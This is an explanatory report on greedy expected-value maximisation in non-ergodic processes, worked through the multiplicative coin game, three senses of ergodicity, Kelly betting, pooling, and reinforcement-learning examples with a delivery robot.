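# Greedy optimisation in non-ergodic processes: why raising the expected return can leave an agent where it started, or worse off

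## The puzzle and the ideas it rests on

Theories of choice under uncertainty usually score an option by its expected value, which is the average of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Always picking the option with the highest score often works well, but it can fail when an agent takes a series of risks and each result carries over into the next. The average over all possible outcomes can then rise every round while the agent's own wealth shrinks. Mathematicians call a process non-ergodic when, roughly, the average over all its possible histories differs from the average along a single history.

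### The coin game

The usual example is a game with a fair coin. A player starts with 100 units of money and, before each toss, stakes a fraction F of current wealth, from 0 (sit the round out) to 1 (stake everything). Heads adds 50% of the amount staked, and tails takes away 40% of it. The player carries the resulting wealth into the next toss, with no money added or withdrawn. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, used an earlier form of the gamble, in which one dollar becomes either $1.50 or $0.60. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, set the starting wealth at 100 and let the player choose F.

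Suppose the player stakes everything and tosses twice. There are four equally likely results.

| First toss | Second toss | Wealth after one toss | Wealth after two tosses | Change from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 150 | 225 | +125 |
| Heads | Tails | 150 | 90 | −10 |
| Tails | Heads | 60 | 90 | −10 |
| Tails | Tails | 60 | 36 | −64 |
| Mean of the four | | 105 | 110.25 | +10.25 |

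The mean rises by 5% with each toss, from 100 to 105 and then to 110.25. But three of the four results are below 100, and the average gain comes entirely from the one player in four who throws two heads.

The coin is fair, the terms favour the player, and the player knows them exactly. On each toss, staking everything has a higher expected value than staking less. But a player who stakes everything twice in a row has a three in four chance of ending up poorer. The puzzle is that making the choice with the highest expected value in every round leaves most players worse off.

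Two tosses are too few to settle much. The share of winners does not fall steadily at first (after three tosses, half of the eight possible results are above 100), but it does fall over a long game. When Baumann and colleagues simulated ten players who staked everything for 1,000 rounds, all ten lost most of their starting 100.

### Expected value and path

The expected value of one toss with 100 at stake is half of 150 plus half of 60, or 105, although every player ends up with either 150 or 60. As Peters and Gell-Mann put it, an expected value is by definition the average over a very large number of parallel copies of the same gamble, so the literature also calls it the ensemble average.

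*Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) uses the same coin to compare simultaneous bets with successive ones. If two purses of 100 are each staked on a separate toss, the combined result is 300, 210, 210 or 120, so three of the four cases now end above the initial 200. With many purses, about half the coins land heads and the total rises by close to 5%. The coin and the odds are the same as in the table above, but the amount staked on one bet no longer depends on the result of the other. The expected value is therefore a good guide for someone who can spread money over many simultaneous bets, and Peters and Gell-Mann grant that it can matter to a member of a large group that pools its resources. They object that a lone decision-maker has no such group to draw on.

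A lone player experiences only one path, meaning one history of the process from its start onwards. For example, "heads, then tails" is a path along which wealth goes from 100 to 150 to 90. Machine learning researchers tend to call paths trajectories or rollouts. Two tosses allow four paths and ten tosses allow 1,024, and the expected value averages over all of them.

### Greedy and far-sighted choice

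Hazewinkel's *Greedy algorithm*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, defines a greedy method as one that takes the best choice available at each step without regard to future consequences. In a gamble, the greedy choice is the action with the highest expected gain at the next step. In the coin game, the expected gain on a toss is 5% of the amount staked, so a greedy player sets F to 1 every time.

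A rule that is greedy in this technical sense can still work well, depending on the problem. Prim's algorithm, for example, connects a set of points with cable by starting at any point and repeatedly adding the unconnected point nearest to the network so far. Although it never looks ahead, it produces a network with the shortest possible total length of cable.

A far-sighted expected-value maximiser, by contrast, maximises the expected total over its whole horizon. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses one point for every time step on the road. The direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot for good. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route brings about 89 points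 per trip on average and the safe route 80, so a greedy robot takes the direct route, and if it keeps doing so, it will almost certainly be destroyed.

A far-sighted robot also counts the deliveries it could lose. The direct route adds 9.1 points to the average trip but lowers the robot's expected earnings from later trips by 1%. The safe route is therefore better whenever the robot can expect more than 910 points from later trips, which is little more than ten trips' worth. The robot still maximises an expected value, but over a longer period, and this keeps it out of the crowd for most of its working life.

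Foresight would help the robot but not the coin player. A commenter on *Meetup Notes*, the write-up of a Seattle discussion group on Ole Peters's work, points out that an investor who maximises expected money over many rounds makes the same bets as one who looks a single round ahead, because each round only multiplies the money the investor brings into it. In the coin game, the greedy player and the far-sighted one therefore both stake everything. The two cases are easy to confuse, but short-sightedness explains only the robot's mistake.

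### The model behind both examples

The robot and the coin player both fit a standard model called a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, and the two together determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. For the robot, the states are "working" and "destroyed", and the actions are the two routes. If the robot is working and takes the direct route, it has a 99% chance of staying in the working state with a reward of 90, and a 1% chance of moving to the destroyed state.

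In the coin game, the size of a win depends on how much the player has already won or lost, but the model does not let rewards depend on earlier rewards. Baumann and colleagues (2026) describe how to fix this by treating current wealth as the state. The stake is then the action, the reward is the change in wealth, and earlier rewards affect the next one only through current wealth.

The model is the usual setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by acting and collecting rewards. Textbooks commonly define the program's aim as maximising the expected sum of rewards over the whole run. A program that did this perfectly would be a far-sighted expected-value maximiser, and it would stake everything in the coin game.

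### Goodhart's law

A player who stakes everything increases the expected return, but what the player presumably cares about goes down. This resembles Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Majka and El-Mhamdi's *The Strong, weak and benign Goodhart's law* gives the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's own wording, from a paper on British monetary policy, was narrower. He wrote that any pattern seen in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

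Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, turn this into a definition. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy that stands in for it. They distinguish four variants, which Garrabrant had first set out in a post called *Goodhart Taxonomy*, with basketball as the running example:

- Regressional: whoever selects for a high score also selects for the error in the score, so a random seven-footer, though tall, is probably not as good as the best player.
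- Extremal: at extreme values of the proxy the old relationship may no longer hold, as with Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, who at 8 feet 11 inches needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: acting on the proxy does nothing for the goal if the proxy does not cause the goal, so a person who wants to be taller gains nothing by taking up basketball.
- Adversarial: once people know which measure counts, those with other aims have a reason to game it, and hopeful players lie about their height.

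*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of Goodhart's law in which optimising an imperfect proxy past some critical point lowers performance on the true objective.

In the coin game, the expected value would be the measure and the player's fortune along a single path would be the goal. The resemblance is real, but the fit is not obvious, because the most familiar ways for a measure to go wrong are absent: the player has no opponent, measures without error and knows every probability.

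### What "returning to the starting state" can mean

People often say that the greedy agent in this puzzle ends up back where it began, which can mean three different things.

Leaving an agent where it started can mean returning it to the same wealth. If a player stakes half their wealth on each coin toss, their total wealth rises 25% on heads and falls 20% on tails. Heads followed by tails takes them from 100 to 125 and back to 100, even though the expected gain is 2.5% a round. If they stake everything, the same two tosses leave them with 90.

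It can also mean gaining nothing on average, meaning that the net gain along a path, divided by the number of rounds, comes to zero. A player can have a long-run average of zero and still lose almost everything. Someone who sinks from 100 to almost nothing over 1,000 rounds has lost only a tenth of a unit per round, and that average loss keeps shrinking towards zero if the game goes on. This is why a coin player who stakes everything is effectively ruined, yet Baumann and colleagues give that player's long-run average reward as zero.

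It can also mean losing everything won. A gambler who keeps playing double or nothing may go from 100 to 200, 400 or 800, but will eventually fall to 0 and have nothing left to bet. The coin game is milder in theory, because tails takes only 40% of the player's wealth, which can approach zero but never reach it. In a related case, the delivery robot keeps the points it has scored but can never score again.

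These outcomes need different explanations because the player who stakes half may pass through 100 many times, whereas the bankrupt gambler and the wrecked robot are permanently stuck.

### Separate literatures

Work on this problem is spread across several fields. Probability theorists have studied when a random process returns to its starting point. Gamblers and investors have a theory of how much to stake, which goes back to a 1956 paper by John Kelly. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) credits both Kelly and an earlier writer, Whitworth, with seeing that expected value is an inadequate guide to gambles whose results multiply. That paper belongs to ergodicity economics, the research programme around Peters, which evaluates a gamble by how one person's wealth changes over time. The four variants of Goodhart's law appear mainly in research on AI alignment, the effort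 to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) still cites them alongside work on agents that optimise a proxy instead of the quality it should match.

These fields are only weakly connected. Reinforcement learning researchers have studied states from which an agent cannot recover and rewards that depend on the past, but Baumann and colleagues (2026) report that the studies they review do not link these topics to the gap between the average over many paths and the average along one. Where the fields do meet, they often disagree. The Seattle group behind *Meetup Notes* spent about five hours on Peters's claims and was not persuaded that standard decision theory is flawed. The group thinks an agent that weighs money by its usefulness, valuing each extra unit less than the one before, already makes sensible choices in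 the coin game. Peters and Gell-Mann think the theory has a more basic fault, because it uses an average over parallel worlds to guide someone who lives in only one.

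## What "ergodic" means, and three senses that are often confused

Ergodicity is a property of some random processes, and researchers use the word in three main senses. Mathematicians apply it to whole systems, probability textbooks apply it to a type of process called a Markov chain, and Baumann and colleagues apply it to rewards. A process can be ergodic in one sense but not in another, so calling a game "non-ergodic" is ambiguous unless the speaker says which sense they mean.

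### The two averages in symbols

Let Xₜ stand for some quantity at step t, such as a player's wealth after toss t. If it can take the values x₁, x₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its expected value at that step is

E[Xₜ] = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …

This averages over all paths at one moment. The time average follows one path and averages over its steps. It is the value, if there is one, that

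(X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ) / n

approaches as n grows without limit. Ole Peters and Alexander Adamou, in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, use "ergodic" only to mean that these two averages are equal. Freak paths are always possible, such as a fair coin that lands heads forever, so the equality only has to hold "almost surely", which means that the paths where it fails have a total probability of zero.

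A fair coin, scored 1 for heads and 0 for tails, passes the test because the expected value of each toss is 1/2 and the share of heads tends to 1/2 along almost every path. The process fails the test if someone first draws the coin at random from a bag holding one fair coin and one two-headed coin, then tosses it forever. Before the draw, the expected value of each toss is 3/4, but along almost every path the share of heads tends to 1/2 if the coin is fair and to 1 if it has two heads.

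The averages can also disagree because the expected value keeps changing, as it does in the coin game, so the time average has no single value to match.

### Systems that do not split

Under the mathematical definition, which does not mention averages, a system is ergodic if it cannot be split into two parts, each with positive probability, such that a history that begins in one part stays there forever. The bag of coins is not ergodic because it splits into histories with the fair coin and histories with the two-headed coin, and tossing never leads from one part to the other.

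Birkhoff's ergodic theorem connects this definition with the two averages for systems that are also stationary, meaning that the probabilities are the same at every step. In a stationary system that does not split, the time average of any quantity with a finite expected value equals that expected value along almost every path.

Stationarity is a separate condition from ergodicity. *Ergodicity and Metric Transitivity*, a chapter of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, remarks that what most books call "ergodic" is really "stationary and ergodic". The difference matters for wealth because wealth is rarely stationary.

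### Markov chains

In a Markov chain, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. A Markov decision process becomes a Markov chain once the agent adopts a fixed rule for choosing its actions. Baumann and colleagues (2026) call such a chain ergodic if it can get from any state to any other and does not run through its states in a fixed cycle. In an ergodic chain with finitely many states, the probability of being in each state settles to a fixed value, wherever the chain started. These values form the stationary distribution.

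Other textbooks define ergodic chains differently. LibreTexts' *Ergodic Markov Chains* requires only that the chain can get from every state to every other, and adds that many books call such chains irreducible. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Markov chain, ergodic* calls a chain ergodic if its probabilities settle to values that do not depend on the starting state. QuantEcon's *Markov Chains*, a chapter of an economics textbook, derives ergodicity directly from irreducibility. It simulates a three-state chain for 10,000 steps from each possible start, and each time the share of steps spent in a given state approaches that state's stationary probability.

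The second condition rules out cycles, such as a light that switches between red and green at every step. This light is ergodic by the LibreTexts definition, because each colour leads to the other, but it fails the definition of Baumann and colleagues because it runs in a fixed cycle. The light is green half the time, so its time average settles. The probability of green at a given step never does. If the light starts on red, that probability is 0, then 1, then 0 again. Ruling out cycles makes the expected value settle, but the time average settles even with a cycle, so the MMiDS textbook's *Limit behavior 2* states the ergodic theorem for all irreducible chains, including those with cycles.

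### Ergodic rewards

For an agent that collects rewards, Baumann and colleagues (2026) define ergodicity directly through the two averages, in a strong and a weaker form.

- **Strong:** at every step, the expected reward equals the time average of the rewards along almost every path. The expected reward must therefore be the same at step 1 as at step 1,000.
- **Asymptotic:** the expected reward may differ from the time average at first, as long as it approaches the time average later on.

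A chain with two states is enough to show the difference. Suppose a delivery robot is either working or in a workshop being repaired after a breakdown. A working robot has a 10% chance of being in the workshop the next day, and a robot in the workshop has a 40% chance of being back at work the next day. The robot earns 10 points for each day it works and none for each day in the workshop.

With these odds, a working spell lasts 10 days on average and a repair lasts 2.5 days, so the robot works 10 days out of every 12.5, or 80% of the time. Along almost every path, it averages 8 points a day. The stationary distribution has the same proportions. In a large fleet with 80% of the robots at work, 8% of the fleet breaks down each day, and 40% of the 20% under repair, also 8% of the fleet, returns to work.

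The expected reward on a given day depends on how the robot starts.

| State on day 1 | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 10 | 9 | 8.5 | 8.25 | 8.13 |
| In the workshop | 0 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Working with probability 80% | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The last row illustrates Theorem 4.1 of Baumann and colleagues. If the chain is ergodic and its first state is drawn from the stationary distribution, the rewards are ergodic in the strong sense. In the proof, the expected reward is the same at every step because a chain that starts in its stationary distribution stays in it. The time average converges to the same number by the law of large numbers for Markov chains.

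The first two rows fall under Theorem 4.2, which allows any starting state. The expected reward starts above or below 8, but the gap halves every day, so the rewards are ergodic in the asymptotic sense. The time average is still 8, because the first days carry less weight as the path gets longer. Theorem 4.2 also does not require that the chain can get from any state to any other. The chain may leave some states for good, provided that it always ends up in the same group of states, keeps moving among them and does not follow a fixed cycle.

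Both theorems assume a finite number of states and actions, fixed transition probabilities, and a reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so rewards can be ergodic without meeting them.

Rewards can be ergodic without being good. The robot that always drives through the crowd is eventually destroyed, and Theorem 4.2 applies because "destroyed" is the only state it never leaves. Its expected reward per trip starts at about 89 points and falls towards zero, and its time average is also zero. Baumann and colleagues list such irreversible states among the things that break ergodicity. That is right for the strong form, but by their theorem this robot's rewards are ergodic in the asymptotic form.

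A time average can also take a very long time to approach its long-run value. If both probabilities in the repair example were a thousand times smaller, the robot would still work 80% of the time in the long run, but it would work for an average of 10,000 days, or about 27 years, before each breakdown. Most owners would never see one. Peters and Adamou therefore accept an expected value as a guide to a single path only if the observer watches for long enough relative to the time it takes for the starting point to stop affecting the process.

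### Cases that separate the senses

Baumann and colleagues (2023) describe an agent that never leaves its starting state and earns 1 at every step, whichever state that is. The Markov chain is not ergodic, because the agent cannot get from one state to another. If the starting state is random, the system also splits into one part for each possible start. But the expected reward at every step and the time average along every path are both 1, so the rewards are ergodic in the strong sense. Showing that a Markov chain is not ergodic is therefore not enough to show that the expected reward misleads the agent.

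In a second case, from Baumann and colleagues (2026), someone deploys the delivery robot in either a small town or a big city, and it cannot travel between them. Suppose each place is equally likely and the robot can drive in three ways, with the following average points per trip.

| Way of driving | Small town | Big city | Expected value before placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 90 | 20 | 55 |
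| Careful | 30 | 80 | 55 |
| Mixed | 70 | 60 | 65 |

Mixed driving has the highest expected value, although fast driving is better in the town and careful driving is better in the city. A robot that drives the mixed way will average either 70 or 60 points, never the expected 65. The process is non-ergodic in all three senses, even though nothing grows or breaks permanently.

The robot can fix this by finding out where it is and calculating the expected value for that place alone, which equals its time average. If it could never tell the two places apart, it would have good reason to drive the mixed way. The expected value misleads the robot only if it keeps averaging over both places when it could have looked around to find out which one it is in.

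The rewards in the coin game fail both the strong and the asymptotic form, because the expected reward moves away from the long-run average as the game goes on. For a player who stakes everything, the expected change in wealth is 5 in the first round, 5.25 in the second and about 626 in the hundredth, while the long-run average change is zero.

Neither theorem applies to the game even if we treat wealth as the state, because wealth can take infinitely many values and its probabilities never settle. Baumann and colleagues compare this with two control problems. In one, a good controller keeps the water in a tank near a chosen level, so the state settles. In the other, a robot has to cover as much distance as possible, so its state should never settle.

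A process whose state never settles falls outside the theorems, but its rewards can still be ergodic. For example, a robot that moves one metre at every step and earns a point per metre gets further and further from its start, but its reward is always 1. The coin game's rewards are non-ergodic because the size of each one depends on the wealth the player has built up or lost.

### An average and a running total

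One published example gets the definition wrong. In section 6.1, Baumann and colleagues (2023) consider a two-state chain in which the agent moves to either state with a probability of 50%, whatever its current state. It earns +1 in one state and −1 in the other. They conclude that the rewards fail the definition because the expected reward is 0 at every step, but the variance of the summed rewards grows without bound.

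The variance of the sum does grow without bound, but the conclusion does not follow, because the definition concerns the average reward, not the sum. Let Sₙ be the sum of the first n rewards, and let a coin toss decide the first state too. The rewards are then independent, each with variance 1, so Sₙ has variance n and is typically about √n from zero. The average reward, Sₙ/n, is therefore typically about √n/n, or 1/√n, from zero.

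| Number of steps | Typical size of the total | Typical size of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

These are typical sizes, whereas the definition concerns what happens along almost every path. By the strong law of large numbers, the average of independent rewards with the same distribution and a finite expected value tends to that value almost surely.

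There is a short proof for rewards of +1 and −1. The expected value of Sₙ⁴ is 3n² − 2n, which is at most 3n². The average is more than 0.1 away from zero only if Sₙ⁴ exceeds 0.0001n⁴. A quantity that is never negative exceeds k times its expected value with probability at most 1/k, so this happens at step n with probability at most 30,000/n². The sum of these bounds over all n is finite, so the expected number of steps at which the average is off by more than 0.1 is also finite, and almost every path has only finitely many such steps. The same argument works for any other margin, so the average tends to 0 on almost every path.

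The expected reward and the time average are both 0, so the rewards are ergodic in the strong sense. Theorem 4.1 of the 2026 paper gives the same result, because this chain meets all its conditions. If the agent always starts in the +1 state, the expected reward is 1 at the first step and 0 from then on, so the rewards are ergodic only in the asymptotic sense.

The running total, which reinforcement learning researchers call the return, does fail the definition. Its expected value is 0 at every step, but a single path wanders further and further from 0, and so does the average of the running totals along that path. After 10,000 steps, this average is typically about 58 away from 0. The paper's remark about unbounded variance would be a good reason to call the total non-ergodic.

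When rewards are +1 and −1, expected rewards therefore accurately predict an agent's long-run average, unlike in the coin game.

### Growing wealth and the dispute over the word

Ergodicity economics has attracted criticism for how it uses the word "ergodicity". Peters wrote in 2019 that the standard theories of choice "make an indiscriminate assumption of ergodicity". Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, cites this phrase as an example of misleading language and finds the assumption unclear. His main complaint, however, is that the programme has produced few testable predictions.

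Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, object that expected utility theory does not assume ergodicity. The theory ranks probability distributions over outcomes by the average usefulness of those outcomes to the person choosing. The choice can be a single decision by one person, with no process over time that could be ergodic or non-ergodic. In their view, only Peters's theory needs an assumption about ergodicity, because it uses an expected value to calculate a long-run growth rate. *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?* (2021), an economist's reply to Peters, makes the milder point that economists know how to handle non-ergodic processes in dynamic models but do not usually consider ergodicity relevant to one-off choices.

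The critics are right about the formula itself, because nothing in the calculation of an expected value refers to time. People assume ergodicity only when they defend the calculation by saying that it shows how a person will fare in the long run.

The word is also a poor fit for wealth. Anything that keeps growing has no stationary distribution and no finite time average, so it fails the definition whether or not it is risky. For example, 100 in a savings account that pays a guaranteed 2% a year becomes 102 after one year and 104.04 after two, and the time average of the balance grows without limit. The balance is therefore non-ergodic by the definition, even though it has only one possible path and its expected value in any year is exactly what the saver will have.

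Peters and his co-authors accept that wealth is the wrong quantity to test. Peters and Gell-Mann write that reasonable models of wealth cannot be stationary, and they conclude that growth rates are the quantities to study. *Log-ergodicity* (2022), a paper on modelling financial markets, likewise treats wealth as generally non-ergodic and its growth rate as ergodic. Economists usually "stationarize" a growing economy before they analyse it, as *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?* points out, and this looks much like the transformation of wealth that Peters proposes.

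Toda shows how a growth rate settles over time, using a model in which an investor keeps a fixed share of wealth in a risky asset. The average growth rate over T years, measured on the logarithm of wealth, has an expected value that does not depend on T and a standard deviation that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. If the investor holds only the risky asset and its volatility is 20% a year, the standard deviation of the growth rate is 20 percentage points after one year and 2 after a hundred. The standard deviation of the logarithm of wealth itself rises tenfold between those two dates.

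Peters and Adamou now say their theory requires two conditions. The long-run growth rate must exist along each path, and it must equal the expected growth rate. They note that the first condition alone is not enough, because a process may consist of several separate parts with different growth rates, as it would if the robot's two towns were two economies. They also state the second condition as a limit, so the growth rate may behave differently at first, as in the asymptotic form of reward ergodicity.

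Growth rates also distinguish the savings account from the coin game. In the account, the expected balance and the actual balance both grow by 2% a year. For the player who stakes everything, expected wealth grows by 5% a round, while wealth along almost every path shrinks at a long-run rate of about 5.1% a round.

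## How the average can grow while almost every path shrinks

When a player stakes everything, heads multiplies wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average of these factors is 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% per toss. Almost every path still declines in the long run, because heads and tails come up about equally often and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9.

### Mean and median wealth

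Let Wₙ be the player's wealth after n tosses, with W₀ = 100. The next toss turns Wₙ into either 1.5Wₙ or 0.6Wₙ with equal probability, so the expected value after that toss is 1.05Wₙ. This holds on every path, because the coin has no memory. Averaging over all paths gives

E[Wₙ₊₁] = 1.05 × E[Wₙ], and therefore E[Wₙ] = 100 × 1.05ⁿ.

On a single path, only the number of heads matters, not their order. If H of the n tosses land heads, then

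Wₙ = 100 × 1.5ᴴ × 0.6ⁿ⁻ᴴ.

A path with equal numbers of heads and tails loses 10% for every two tosses, equivalent to multiplying wealth by √0.9, or about 0.949, at each toss. After losing 40%, a player needs a gain of about 67% to recover, but heads brings only 50%.

Over a long game, nearly every path has close to equal numbers of heads and tails. The law of large numbers makes this precise, but it applies to sums, and wealth is a product. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. Each toss adds either ln 1.5 (about 0.405) or ln 0.6 (about −0.511) to the logarithm of wealth. These steps are independent and have the same distribution, so along almost every path

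(1/n) ln(Wₙ/W₀) → ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6 = ½ ln 0.9 ≈ −0.0527.

This limit is the growth rate. It is negative, so the logarithm of wealth falls without bound and wealth tends to zero. In Peters and Gell-Mann's terms, the change in the logarithm of wealth is the ergodic quantity in this gamble.

The median wealth, which divides the richer half of players from the poorer half, follows the typical path. After 100 tosses, the median player has thrown 50 heads and has 100 × 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.52 units left.

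| Tosses | Mean wealth | Median wealth | Heads needed to be ahead | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 163 | 59 | 6 | 38% |
| 100 | 13,150 | 0.52 | 56 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ | 558 | 0.01% |

A player needs heads on more than about 55.7% of tosses to be ahead, however long the game lasts. The share of heads is typically within 5 percentage points of 50% after 100 tosses, and within 1.6 points after 1,000. Getting enough heads to be ahead is therefore fairly common after 100 tosses but very rare after 1,000.

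The chance of being ahead rises from 25% after two tosses to 50% after three, then falls to 31% after four and returns to 50% after five. It fluctuates because the number of heads needed to be ahead is a whole number and doesn't rise with every toss. A player needs two heads after two tosses, and still only two after three. These jumps get smaller as the game goes on, and the chance tends to zero.

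### The few paths that carry the mean

If nearly everyone loses, the mean can rise only because a few players win enormous amounts. *Large deviations* (Young, 2009) gives an extreme example, in which each round either doubles a quantity or reduces it to zero, with equal probability. After N rounds, one of the 2ᴺ possible sequences has grown by a factor of 2ᴺ and all the others are at zero. The mean is unchanged, but it now comes entirely from that one sequence.

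In the coin game, most of the mean comes from unusually lucky paths. At each toss, heads contributes half of 1.5, or 0.75, to the average factor of 1.05, and tails contributes half of 0.6, or 0.3. Heads therefore supplies 0.75/1.05, or five sevenths, of that average. Over many tosses, the mean weights the paths as if the coin landed heads five times in seven, so most of it comes from players who throw about 71 heads in 100. The results after 100 tosses break down as follows.

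| Heads in 100 tosses | Final wealth | Share of players | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 or fewer | Below 100 | 86.4% | 0.03% |
| 56 to 62 | 126 to about 30,700 | 13.0% | 2.6% |
| 63 to 70 | About 76,800 to 47 million | 0.6% | 38.6% |
| 71 or more | 117 million or more | 0.0016% | 58.7% |

More than half of the mean comes from about one player in 62,000. The path of 100 heads adds almost nothing to the mean, because its enormous prize does not make up for its tiny probability.

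The mean also depends on someone being able to pay those prizes. If the rules capped final wealth at a million units, the mean after 100 tosses would fall from 13,150 to about 2,160, while the median would stay at 0.52.

Simulations tend to miss the lucky paths. Among 1,000 simulated players, the chance that even one throws 71 or more heads is about 1.6%, so their average will usually fall far short of 13,150. *Random multiplicative processes*, teaching notes from Clark University, explains that the most probable results dominate a small simulation. With more trials, the observed average jumps about as rare results turn up, and it settles at the true mean only when there are enough rare results.

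In longer games, it takes far more players for their average to come close to the expected value. After 200 tosses, about half of the expected value comes from players with at least 143 heads, and only about one player in two billion gets that many.

### The growth rate at other stakes

A player who stakes a fraction F of their wealth multiplies it by 1 + 0.5F on heads and by 1 − 0.4F on tails. The same argument as before gives the growth rate

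G(F) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5F) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4F) = ½ ln(1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²).

Inside the last bracket, the term 0.1F reflects the favourable odds and grows in proportion to the stake. The term −0.2F² reflects the loss from fluctuations. Its size grows with the square of the stake, so it is smaller than the first term at small stakes but outweighs it at large ones. The bracket has slope 0.1 − 0.4F, which is zero at F = 0.25, so G is highest there. This is the Kelly stake, and it gives a growth rate of about 0.0062, or 0.62% a round.

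Expected wealth has no such peak. It grows by a factor of 1 + 0.05F a round, so a higher stake always raises it.

| Stake F | Mean after 100 tosses | Median after 100 tosses | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 346 | 186 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 1,181 | 100 | 46% |
| 0.75 | 3,970 | 15 | 31% |
| 1 | 13,150 | 0.52 | 14% |

Above the Kelly stake, every increase raises the mean and lowers the median. Long-run growth stays positive until the stake reaches 0.5, where it is zero, and is negative above that. Baumann and colleagues prove that, in this game, F = 1 maximises the expected return and F = 0.25 maximises the expected logarithm of the return.

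### Kelly's gambler and later proofs

The Kelly stake comes from work on communication. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire and can still bet on them at even money. If the messages are always right, the gambler should bet everything each time. If they are sometimes wrong, betting everything still maximises expected capital, but the first wrong message bankrupts the gambler.

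Kelly instead chose the stake that maximises the growth rate. If the wire is right with probability q and wrong with probability p, that stake is a fraction q − p of current capital, so a gambler whose wire is right 60% of the time should bet 20%. Kelly's main result was that this growth rate, measured with logarithms to base 2, equals the rate at which the wire transmits information, as Claude Shannon had defined it.

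Kelly also showed that, in an endless series of bets, this gambler will with probability one eventually get ahead of anyone who always stakes a different fraction, and stay ahead. He conceded that for a fixed number of bets, the choice depends on how the gambler values being rich against being broke. His result therefore doesn't settle whether a high growth rate is the right aim.

Five years later, Breiman's *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* extended the comparison to strategies that change the stake during the game. Any such strategy has zero probability of outgrowing Kelly's without limit, and one that does not come close enough to Kelly's in the long run ends up infinitely far behind. Breiman also showed that, as the target wealth gets very large, no strategy has a shorter expected time to reach it than Kelly's. *Optimal strategies for repeated games* later extended Kelly's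 and Breiman's results from gambles with finitely many outcomes to more general ones.

One of Breiman's results looks surprising in the coin game. One player stakes everything on each toss, while the Kelly player stakes a quarter of their wealth on the same tosses. Heads multiplies the first player's wealth by 1.5 and the Kelly player's by 1.125, so the ratio of the first player's wealth to the Kelly player's rises by a third. Tails multiplies their wealth by 0.6 and 0.9, so the ratio falls by a third. The expected ratio therefore stays at exactly 1, as it would if the first player staked any other fixed fraction. The player who stakes everything has much higher expected wealth, but no expected advantage when wealth is measured relative to the Kelly player's. Along almost every path, the ratio tends to zero.

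*The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (Thorp, 2006) gives a formula for bets whose possible gain and loss differ in size. The best stake is the expected gain per unit staked, divided by the product of the possible gain and the possible loss. For the coin game this is 0.05/(0.5 × 0.4), or 0.25.

Thorp's example is a coin that wins 53% of the time at even money. The Kelly stake is 6%, and at that stake it takes about 385 bets to double the player's money. In this report's coin game, the typical player at the Kelly stake doubles their wealth in about 112 tosses. A player who always stakes more than about 12% on Thorp's coin is almost certain to be ruined, even though every bet is favourable.

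### The same coin with fixed bets

The growth rate matters here because each result changes the amount at stake in the next round. Peters and Gell-Mann compare this with a version in which gains and losses stay the same size. Suppose a player wins 50 units on each head and loses 40 on each tail, whatever their wealth, and can go into debt. After 100 tosses, expected and median wealth are both 600. The chance of being ahead is about 86% after 100 tosses and more than 99.9% after 1,000.

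In this version, the average gain per toss tends to 5 on almost every path, so the expected gain is a good guide for a lone player. Kelly described a similar case, in which a gambler's wife allows him to bet one dollar a week but not to reinvest his winnings. The gambler should then maximise expected value on every bet. Kelly used logarithms because they add up over repeated bets when winnings are reinvested, not because of how much the gambler enjoys each extra dollar.

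A 1959 textbook by Chernoff and Moses overlooked this distinction. It advised anyone who can repeat a game with a favourable expected value many times to do so, because their money is bound to increase. The advice is sound for the coin game with fixed bets, but Peters and Gell-Mann object that the claim is false for the game with reinvestment.

### Sharing after every toss

Players who stake everything can still get close to the 5% average if they pool their money. Suppose N players each toss their own coin, then combine their money and divide it equally after every round. If k of them throw heads, everyone's wealth is multiplied by 0.6 + 0.9k/N.

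Two players get a factor of 1.5 if both throw heads, 1.05 if one does and 0.6 if neither does. The growth rate for each of them is

¼ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 1.05 + ¼ ln 0.6 ≈ −0.002.

This is almost enough to stop the decline, and a third player makes growth positive.

| Players sharing | Growth rate per round | Typical wealth of each after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.053 | 0.52 |
| 2 | −0.002 | 82 |
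| 3 | +0.016 | 480 |
| 10 | +0.039 | 5,120 |
| 100 | +0.048 | about 12,000 |
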